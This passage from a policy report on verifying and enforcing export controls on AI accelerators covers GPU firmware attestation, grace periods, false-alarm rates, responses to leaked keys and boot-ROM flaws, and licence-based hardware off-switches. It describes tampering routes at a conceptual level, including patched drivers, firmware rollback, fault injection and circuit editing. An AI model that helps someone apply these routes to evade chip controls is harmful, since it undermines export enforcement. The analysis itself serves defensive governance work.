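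However, checking for a minimum firmware version remotely only detects old firmware. The GPU can still run the old version and train models at full speed, so the rule deters only a holder who needs to pass the check.

A list of approved versions is safer than a single minimum version number. Nvidia maintains several driver branches at once, so a late release in the 550 series may include a fix that a higher-numbered release lacks.

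Expiring certificates can also retire old versions automatically. In Nvidia's sample report, the certificates for the driver and VBIOS manifests expire in February and April 2027, while the GPU's own certificate lasts until the end of 9999. Nvidia tells users to install a newer version when a manifest's certificate expires. The operator should track those dates, because a missed one could make thousands of untampered GPUs fail the check at once.

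### How long holders get to update

According to Intel, grace periods exist because a verifier that raised its minimum version on the day of a release could deny service to a large percentage of users.

Intel allows a long grace period by default. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, verifiers can request "early" reference data on the day Intel discloses a flaw, but the default data changes 12 months later. For flaws disclosed on 12 August 2025, the default changed on 12 August 2026. The security company Fortanix objected that a cloud operator could leave a fix uninstalled for a year without the customer being able to tell. Intel responded by numbering each set of reference data so that a verifier can see which set it has and request a particular one, as Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. The default delay is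 still 12 months.

A one-year grace period for updating firmware is too long for a governance check on Nvidia's hardware. New DGX H100 firmware comes out about every three and a half months, so a chip holder could be three releases behind.

Some update packages don't change the GPU's firmware, so a deadline should apply to a component, not the whole package. For example, Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, lists no GPU fixes and the same H100 VBIOS as the December 2025 release.

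Installation is fairly quick. Nvidia estimates that the GPU part of the July package takes about 11 minutes to install, and the part for the rest of the server takes 69 to 85 minutes. A company with 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would have 1,250 servers to update. Updating the GPUs one server at a time would take nearly ten days, but doing 50 servers at once would take less than five hours, plus restarts. Most of the delay probably comes from testing the release and waiting for training runs to finish.

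A grace period of thirty days therefore seems reasonable for a serious flaw, with more time for routine releases. Intel recommends a similar approach for its processors, in which the verifier checks the platform's status, then whether its date falls within the grace period, and then which security advisories apply. The last step lets the verifier's operator shorten the period for a flaw that affects the governance check.

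### Failed and missing reports

Attestation can fail because of the GPU, the network or the verifier, and the policy has to treat these cases differently. For example, error code 5001 from Nvidia's attestation service means that it had trouble reaching the certificate-status service, which calls for another attempt. Code 5002 means that the certificate is revoked, which may call for an investigation.

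When measurements don't match, Nvidia advises the user to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the problem remains, Nvidia says to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner. That is good advice for a cloud customer, but in export control the machine's owner may be the suspect. A reset also gives the holder a chance to load approved firmware, so a later pass shouldn't erase the earlier failure. The verifier should keep the failed report and send the next challenge without warning.

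The rules need a separate deadline for missing reports. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. But chips can also stop reporting for innocent reasons. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* describes a VBIOS fault that made Blackwell GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous use. If a company had started a whole cluster on the same day, many of its GPUs might have stopped reporting at about the same time.

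A policy could combine these rules as follows. The deadlines are suggestions:

| Result | What the verifier does | Who hears first | When BIS hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier or network error | Tries again and records no failure | The verifier's operator | If the error outlasts the deadline for silence |
| Old version, within the grace period | Accepts it with a warning | The holder | Never, if the holder updates in time |
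| Old version, after the grace period | Rejects it | The holder and the exporter | After 7 days without an update |
| Measurements don't match | Keeps the report and sends a new challenge | The exporter and Nvidia | After 7 days without an explanation |
| GPU certificate revoked | Rejects it | The exporter | The same day |
| No report | Keeps sending challenges | The holder and the exporter | After 14 days without proof of a fault |

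The holder of a broken GPU could prove the failure by returning the board to the manufacturer or having an inspector visit. An email from the holder wouldn't be enough.

Some verification systems could also disable chips. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with these systems, for example requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Shared approval would also limit the damage if the verifier made a mistake.

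### An illustrative count of false alarms

Suppose a verifier checks *N* = 10,000 GPUs every day, and an honest GPU fails any one check with probability *p*. If failures are independent and the verifier investigates only after *k* failures in a row, the expected number of false alarms per day is about

*A* = *N* × *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 1, that is 10 a day. With *p* = 0.01% it is 1 a day. These rates are invented, but they show how much the rule matters:

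| When the verifier investigates | False alarms if *p* = 0.1% | False alarms if *p* = 0.01% | Added delay for a GPU that always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every failure | 3,650 a year | 365 a year | None |
| After two days in a row | About 4 a year | One in 27 years | 1 day |
| After three days in a row | One in 270 years | Practically none | 2 days |
| After three failures in a 30-day period | About 3 every 2 years | One in 700 years | 2 days |

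If each investigation took four hours, 3,650 of them would keep eight or nine people busy all year. The Congressional Budget Office expected the whole Chip Security Act to need ten people. Waiting for a second failure before investigating would reduce the work to about two days a year and delay detection by only one day, a delay well worth accepting in a check meant to find diverted chips.

The "in a row" rules can miss a holder who returns to approved firmware after each failure, because that holder might never fail twice in a row. Counting failures over 30 days catches such a holder. If the holder failed half the checks at random, the third failure would come after six days on average.

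Real failures are also less independent than the formula assumes. A Hopper GPU with repaired memory could fail every day until its owner updated the driver, so waiting for a second failure wouldn't help. The verifier should open one investigation per GPU and add later failures to it.

A mistake in the verifier can affect thousands of machines at once. Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* reported that Intel's "early" reference data had required too large an update from some processors since mid-May 2025. Intel planned to correct the first three product families on 8 August, about 12 weeks later. Nvidia also changed its certificate-status service in August 2025, in a way it described as incompatible with older software. If hundreds of GPUs with the same firmware fail on the same day, the operator should suspect the verifier first.

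### If Nvidia can patch the flaw

Suppose someone finds a bug in GSP-RM that lets the host interfere with a location check. Nvidia can replace GSP-RM, so the response would go in this order:

1. Nvidia writes the fix, raises the firmware's security version and prepares a new reference manifest.
2. Server makers test the fix and add it to their own packages.
3. Nvidia and the server makers publish the fix, and the verifier's operator confirms that updated GPUs pass.
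4. Holders install it during the grace period.
5. The operator removes the old version from the approved list, and Nvidia revokes its manifest.
6. Nvidia's firmware raises the fuse value on updated GPUs, so that their holders can't go back.

Nvidia can put a manifest's certificate on hold before revoking it, and Nvidia's verifier has an option to accept certificates that are on hold. An operator could accept them with a warning during the grace period and reject them afterwards.

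The grace period should start when the fix is available for the holder's model of server, because server makers release some fixes themselves and a fix may be ready before or after the security bulletin. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) covers flaws in the management controller of AMD's MI300X accelerators, which Supermicro fixed in its own GPU firmware bundle, version 24.12. If that number is a date, the fix was ready about two months before the bulletin. But the notes for the DGX H100's management controller link an August 2023 security bulletin to version 23.09.20, which Nvidia apparently built in September.

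AMD needed 83 days to give computer makers the fix for its microcode flaw. The exposure would last 143 days if Nvidia took as long, server makers needed another 30 days, and holders then had 30 days to install the fix. It would last longer if an attacker had found the bug before Nvidia learned of it. Once the holders' deadline passed, a holder who hadn't updated could still exploit the bug but could no longer pass attestation, unless the bug let the old firmware forge its own measurements.

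### If a key leaks

The response depends on which key has leaked, because different people have to act:

| Leaked key | What a thief could do | Who has to act | How long the exposure lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Write firmware that GPUs accept | Nvidia, then every holder | Until each GPU stops accepting the key |
| Manifest signing key | Make altered measurements look approved | Nvidia, then every verifier | Until verifiers reject the old certificate |
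| One GPU's identity key | Answer for that GPU from anywhere | Nvidia, then every verifier | Until verifiers reject that GPU's certificate |

A firmware signing key is the hardest key to replace. Nvidia would have to create a new key, sign every release that customers still need, and ship an update that makes GPUs reject the old key. Nvidia hasn't said publicly whether its data-centre GPUs can be updated to reject a key. GPU holders who wanted to use the stolen key would refuse the update. Meanwhile, the verifier should keep rejecting unknown firmware hashes, because this may still expose altered firmware.

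For the other two keys, Nvidia and the verifiers can act without the holder. Nvidia revokes the certificate, and each verifier then fetches the new status. The exporter should also ask for the affected GPU, because its replies no longer prove anything. Nvidia advises taking a GPU with a revoked certificate out of use and finding a replacement.

A verifier can miss a revocation if it relies on an old stored list. For the TEE.fail research, academics built a bot that forged attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists and told operators to fetch them again after 9 November 2025. The sample verification tool that came with the bot still used an old list, so it accepted the forgeries.

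With daily refreshes, the list would add at most a day to the exposure, but an operator who never refreshed it would accept fakes indefinitely. This matters for sites with no internet connection, where the verifier described in Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* stores manifests and certificate-status data locally. A governance policy should set a maximum age for that data, perhaps 24 hours, and treat older data as a verifier error.

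The exposure starts with the theft, which may happen long before anyone notices. The verifier should look for duplicate responses, because the same GPU appearing to answer from two distant places within a few minutes might indicate a stolen identity key.

### If the boot ROM is flawed

No update can repair a flaw in the boot ROM of a chip that has left the factory. Nvidia should first work out which models have the flaw and whether an attacker has to open each server to exploit it. It should then tell the verifier's operator and BIS privately, before publishing anything. If the flaw is in a recovery mode, Nvidia may be able to disable that mode with an update, but only on GPUs whose holders install it.

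The operator then has to stop treating a pass from those models as proof. Nvidia could revoke all their certificates, but honest and dishonest holders would both fail, and the verifier couldn't tell who had used the flaw. It would be better to keep collecting reports, which would still catch holders who stop reporting or evade the checks carelessly, and to add evidence that doesn't come from the GPU. BIS could require on-site inspections for the affected models. Baker and colleagues also describe devices outside the chip, such as power meters and taps on the network between GPUs, some of which a data centre could add to existing hardware. They expect that attackers could get around these too until the technology improves.

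If inspections aren't possible, the remaining option is to replace the chips. Replacing 10,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, so BIS and Nvidia should decide in advance who would pay. Nvidia would also have to correct the ROM in new chips, and the risk of tampering would remain until the last flawed chip stopped working.

One argument for accepting this risk is that AI accelerators soon become outdated. If the newest accelerators doubled in speed every two years, a six-year-old model would run at an eighth of the speed of a new one. Cloud companies would replace it to save electricity and space, which would also take the flaw out of service.

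Smugglers, however, may keep their chips much longer, because a buyer who can't legally get a new accelerator may have no alternative to an old one. Suppose someone finds a flaw three years after a model's launch. A cloud company that replaces its GPUs after six years could exploit it for three years, but a smuggler who runs them for ten could exploit it for seven. Retired GPUs may also end up on the second-hand market, where smugglers can buy them. It is uncertain how long smuggled accelerators stay in use, but the short-lifetime argument is much more convincing for supervised companies than for smugglers, who are the main concern of export controls.

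After a published end-of-support date, Intel no longer assesses a processor for flaws, and the processor can no longer get a positive attestation result. Nvidia could announce such a date for each generation of GPU. Owners would then know when they had to retire their GPUs or accept inspections instead of attestation.

### Who tests the firmware independently

Baker and colleagues want companies and intelligence agencies to try to break the security features of AI chips. They also suggest pilot programmes and a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for further research. Drawing on a workshop with hardware-security researchers, it lists protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

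Independent review already exists for ordinary data-centre security. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs, launched a review programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023 with Microsoft and Google. Before that, security audit results usually went only to the data-centre company involved.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a review that begins with the reviewer and manufacturer agreeing on a threat model, a description of who might attack the device and how. The review then has up to three stages, covering flaws in a single component, interactions between components, and physical attacks. In one recent physical test, the reviewers disturbed a device's main chip to try to get past secure boot, and soon showed that such an attack was plausible.

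A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. The manufacturer also decides whether to publish the short report, so a missing report could mean that nobody reviewed the product or that the manufacturer disliked the findings.

In January 2026 OCP added S.O.L.I.D., a list of security requirements that reviewers can check. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes one company's review service, the requirements include:

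- rollback protection;
- firmware measurements available through SPDM 1.5 or later;
- firmware signatures that can resist quantum computers;
- a root of trust with protection against fault injection.

The requirements apply to accelerators too. Hopper and Blackwell probably don't meet all of them, since Nvidia's GPU attestation reports use SPDM 1.1 and the known firmware signatures use RSA or elliptic curves. A reviewer can still explain why a product is secure even if it doesn't meet a requirement.

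IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* also lists a separate audit that the company can perform for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

These programmes mainly serve buyers who want their own hardware to be secure. A reviewer who assumes a trustworthy owner could approve a GPU whose owner can easily turn off a location check. An official who wants to rely on a review should therefore insist that the threat model treat the owner as a possible attacker, with full control of the host and physical possession of the board, and should ask to read the detailed report.

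Each review covers one firmware version of one product, and reviewers examine the changes when a new version comes out. It would be safer for a verifier to accept an urgent fix at once and give Nvidia a deadline for having it reviewed. If the verifier's approved list included only reviewed versions, the flawed version would keep passing checks while the fix waited for review.

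## Consider moving the check out of updatable software

A chip's holder loses very little by blocking a location check today, because the accelerator keeps computing whether or not the verifier gets a reply. Three proposed designs could change that by stopping the chip unless it regularly receives permission to run. One enforces this in signed firmware, another in circuits spread across the silicon, and the third in a separate processor sealed in the same enclosure as the accelerator.

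### A licence check in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes the design that a manufacturer could deploy fastest. A regulator issues licences, small signed files that each let one chip run for a set number of clock cycles. The firmware uses them like this:

1. At start-up, it looks for an unused licence in the chip's protected memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than any used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
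3. It records the licence number and adds the cycles to an allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as the chip runs. At zero it stops the chip until another licence arrives.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. It would last 6.6 days at 1.75 billion cycles per second, roughly the clock speed of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a milder version from the think tank RAND, in which a GPU without a licence slows to 1% of its normal performance.

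Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and could deploy it to new and existing chips within a year. The work would be quick because the design reuses signature checks, rollback protection and protected memory that some chips already have. For the H100, Petrie cites an Nvidia product brief for the H100 NVL, which states that the board's external root-of-trust chip provides "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". This is the clearest public statement that a Hopper board can block old firmware, but it covers firmware stored on the board, whereas GSP-RM comes with the driver. Nvidia would have to show equivalent protection for GSP-RM or put the licence check somewhere else.

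A licence makes a patched driver much less useful. The driver can drop location challenges and leave the GPU running, but if it drops licences, the GPU eventually stops. A replacement driver has the same problem if the GPU can't compute without the firmware that enforces the licence.

Rollback remains possible on any chip whose fuse value is too low. Petrie suggests attesting that value and making the chip's warranty depend on the update, though the warranty would matter little to a smuggler. A flaw in the signing would still defeat the check, because the chip verifies the firmware at a single point. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker could use fault injection to make the chip accept unsigned firmware.

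The licences create new weaknesses. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could license any chip, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. A holder could also stockpile licences or interfere with the cycle counter.

It is hard for a chip to keep a reliable record of which licences it has used, because the host can often rewrite ordinary memory. Petrie proposes using spare fuses for this record, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last 18 days on average to cover five years. Turning off the power forfeits the rest of the current licence, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses sooner. The chip could instead send the regulator a random number to sign at every start-up, but then it couldn't start work until the reply arrived.

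### Thousands of security blocks in each accelerator

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the enforcement into the silicon. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as an addition or the choice of whether to send data left or right. The blocks work independently:

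1. A block generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs it, and the signed reply is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its wiring, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops its operation, and the chip's results become faulty.

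The allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on. The random number prevents anyone from reusing a licence. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks and every block received two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> licences. The chance that a new random number matched any of the old ones would be about

3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> / 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−25</sup>

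The blocks run no firmware, so this design closes all four main tampering routes. A patched or replacement driver can only carry messages, there is no older firmware to load, and a stolen signing key can't change the wiring.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

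of the chip. Petrie gives no price, but warns that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and would need substantial help from its designer. The authoriser would have costs too. The million chips in the example would need about 230,000 signatures per second. Ordinary servers could produce them, but the authoriser should keep its private key in specially protected hardware, which is usually slower.

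The case for the design's resistance to attack rests on reasoning, not on tests of a finished chip. Petrie wants it to withstand a secret project with $1 billion that is trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each chip. It might use a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rewire circuits, but the most common type is too coarse for the smallest features of modern accelerators. The attacker would also have to make thousands of edits without damaging the operations beside them. If each edit succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of completing *n* edits is

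*P* = *q*<sup>*n*</sup>

If an attacker had to make 10,000 edits to a chip and each succeeded 99.9% of the time, about one chip in 22,000 would survive. At 99.99%, more than a third would, so the protection depends heavily on how good the attacker's tools become.

Using many blocks doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. A logical error in the design would appear in all 10,000, and an attacker might find a route through the chip that no block controls. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the layout and mixing several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography.

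One variant uses no cryptography at all. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and a licence must contain the 50 bits that the block requests. Petrie assumes that after five years an attacker might know half of the secret bits. Guessing the other 25 or so would take about 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or a year at one per second. But this is too optimistic if the attacker can get a new request after each failure, because some requests will happen to ask mostly for known bits. Each requested bit is then known or correctly guessed with probability 3/4, so the average number of attempts is

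(4/3)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 1.8 million

which takes about three weeks. Requesting more bits or adding a longer delay would solve the problem, but only if the designer noticed it before manufacture.

The main design is also hard to use for export control, because its random numbers don't identify the chip they came from. Its blocks hold no secret that could identify them, though this also leaves an attacker nothing to extract. A licensed company in Osaka could submit numbers from GPUs in Shenzhen as if they came from its own. Some of Petrie's variants give each block its own identifier or key, which would let the authoriser limit a licence to a particular chip, though it would still need separate evidence of where that chip was.

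### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious system, flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It adds a guarantee processor to supervise the accelerator and puts both in an enclosure that detects tampering. The guarantee processor could sign reports about the chip's location or the amount of computation used to produce a model. Its operator could also set it to block work that breaks a rule.

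If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing fuses. The tamper sensors and response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor. The host could change or replace its driver, but any driver would still have to use that path. A retrofitted version could use the network card instead. Data-centre operators can already swap network cards, so this version is easier to install, but it is also easier to remove unless the enclosure protects the card. A network card also doesn't control everything the host sends to a GPU in the same server.

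Unlike the security blocks, the guarantee processor runs updatable firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update should need signatures from *k* of *n* approved parties, so that someone who stole one key couldn't change the rules. Their sample code counts valid signatures but doesn't compare version numbers, so it would need the rollback protection they list separately. If a holder never updated the firmware, the guarantee processor could stop the accelerator after, say, three months without an update. A mistake in the processor's signature check would still let in altered firmware.

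The enclosure is difficult to build. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard, none known publicly to have been broken, but they think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures. An accelerator enclosure also has to let out far more heat than those devices, up to 1,200 watts for a B200. Repairs are difficult if opening the enclosure destroys the chip, so Petrie and Aarne consider including spare accelerators. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, a hypothetical rate, an enclosure with eight GPUs would have a 34% chance of containing a failed one within a year, and one with 72 would have a 98% chance.

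The published timelines vary with how closely the system has to fit into the chip:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) | Convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, with a concerted effort |
| Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Less than two years to design and test one version, followed by retrofitting |
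| Petrie and Aarne, easy integration | Deployment in two to four years |
| Petrie and Aarne, built into new accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier of AI development |

The last estimate allows one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become uncompetitive. If Nvidia started in January 2027, the older chips would become uncompetitive between late 2030 and late 2034. Smugglers might keep using them for longer.

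Progress has been slower than hoped in the 2024 memo. A prototype that measures power use existed by April 2025, but a year later *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed flexHEG and embedded off-switches as ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne suggest spending $10 million to $100 million on development outside the chip companies. A location check would mainly need the enclosure and the guarantee processor, which they estimate would take 14 to 54 person-years before integration. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) warns that buyers have to involve accelerator makers while the makers are planning a chip's architecture, because hardware security features take years to develop.

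| Route or risk | Firmware licence | Embedded security blocks | FlexHEG on the main data path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched driver | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Replacement driver | Closed if the GPU needs the licensing firmware to compute | Closed | Closed |
| Rollback | Closed only on chips with a high enough fuse value | Closed | The guarantee processor needs its own protection |
| Flaw in firmware signing | Open | Closed | A flaw in the guarantee processor could defeat it |
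| New openings | Stolen licence key, reused licences, altered cycle counter | Stolen authorisation key, a path around the blocks, an error in every block | Breached enclosure, misuse of updates, false tamper alarms |

The flexHEG column assumes that the guarantee processor can stop the accelerator. If it only sends reports, a patched driver can still block them.

### A fixed check is also hard to repair

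If attackers can't alter a chip's hardware, its maker can't repair it either. The security blocks, for example, have a public key built into their wiring, so the manufacturer can't replace it. Anyone who stole the matching private key could license every chip with that wiring, and if every copy of the private key were lost, honest owners' chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends backups, shared control of the keys and a different key for each batch of chips. These precautions reduce the risk or limit the damage, but the manufacturer still couldn't repair a chip after sale.

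The manufacturer could build in a master licence to permanently unlock chips that have faulty blocks. This would help honest customers, but if the licence leaked, it would also unlock every smuggled chip of that model.

Updates can fix mistakes in FlexHEG, but anyone with enough signing keys could use one to weaken the check. To reassure owners, Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback mode that would always let the chip run at reduced speed and that no later update could remove. Patching a flaw in that mode would require users' cooperation, they warn, so even a flexible design can contain a part that nobody can reliably repair.

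A flaw in a check that can't be updated, such as one in a boot ROM, would last as long as the chip. If a flexHEG maker took 83 days to prepare a fix, as AMD did for its microcode flaw, and holders then had three months to install it, the exposure would last about six months. This assumes the flaw didn't also let holders avoid updates.

It therefore makes sense to put as little as possible in fixed hardware. A signature check and a counter are small enough to examine thoroughly before manufacture. The rules about acceptable locations, firmware versions and grace periods can stay with the authoriser, who can change them without altering the chip.

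### The dispute over built-in controls

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argues that a single control built into hardware is always a bad idea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company called such controls "permanent flaws" and a gift to hackers. Reber compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in government access, and to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

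CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, replies that location verification would only measure how long a signal takes to travel, and that a chip would keep working normally even if it moved. The group goes too far when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the clause it quotes, nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch, but a manufacturer would still be free to add one. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad and the group wants Congress to pass the bill.

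For a check that only reports, the supporters have the better argument. An attacker who took it over might learn where chips were or send false locations, but the check would contain no command to stop a GPU. Nvidia could also fix flaws in the check if it were ordinary software. The check could still add risk, because any new code that handles outside messages can contain bugs. A bug in GSP firmware could be serious, since the GSP has wide access to the rest of the GPU.

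CAIS Action Fund also promises that the chip's owner would control the location software. This is a good answer to the charge that the software would be a backdoor, but it weakens export control because a dishonest owner could edit or remove the software.

Nvidia itself now requires some reporting. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that certain overseas cloud providers would have to verify their chips' locations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, adds that they must use Fleet Intelligence and that Nvidia will send inspectors. The page's title calls this "hardware-level location tracking", but the Fleet Intelligence agent is an ordinary program on the host, so the inspections may provide stronger evidence.

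Reber's objections are much stronger against designs that can disable chips. A flaw in the embedded blocks would be permanent, whereas Nvidia could repair a firmware licence check on chips whose holders installed the update. Using thousands of blocks avoids a single point of failure on the chip, but if they all accept the same authorisation key, that key becomes a single point of failure. The Clipper Chip comparison fits these designs better than it fits a location check, because Clipper and chip licensing both depend on somebody guarding a powerful key. However, a licence key lets its holder permit or refuse computation, not read private data.

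The licence designs have no "off" command for a hacker to send. A hacker could still stop chips by shutting down the authoriser until their licences ran out. If licences last seven days and chips renew at evenly spread times, only when the old licence expires, a two-day outage would stop

2 / 7 ≈ 29%

of them. Renewing a few days early would prevent this for chips that stayed on. But the security blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off, so a chip that lost power during the outage couldn't resume work until the authoriser recovered.

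A government could also withhold licences to pressure another country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this political objection more important than the engineering problems. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system could invite abuse, and suggest requiring several major states to approve its rules.

Location verification needs no kill switch, as its supporters say, but some researchers and legislators want to go further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would disable a chip's key functions if the chip crossed an unauthorised border, and Congressman Foster's planned bill would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Nvidia therefore has some reason to expect that a reporting requirement could lead to demands for an off-switch.

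A chip that disabled itself after crossing a border would need outside evidence of its location. It would also have to stop working when that evidence was missing, because otherwise the holder could defeat the rule by unplugging the network. Accidental failures would then be much more disruptive. If 10 of a company's 10,000 GPUs wrongly failed a check that only reported failures, somebody would have to investigate, but if the same failures disabled those GPUs, they could halt a training run that used all 10,000.
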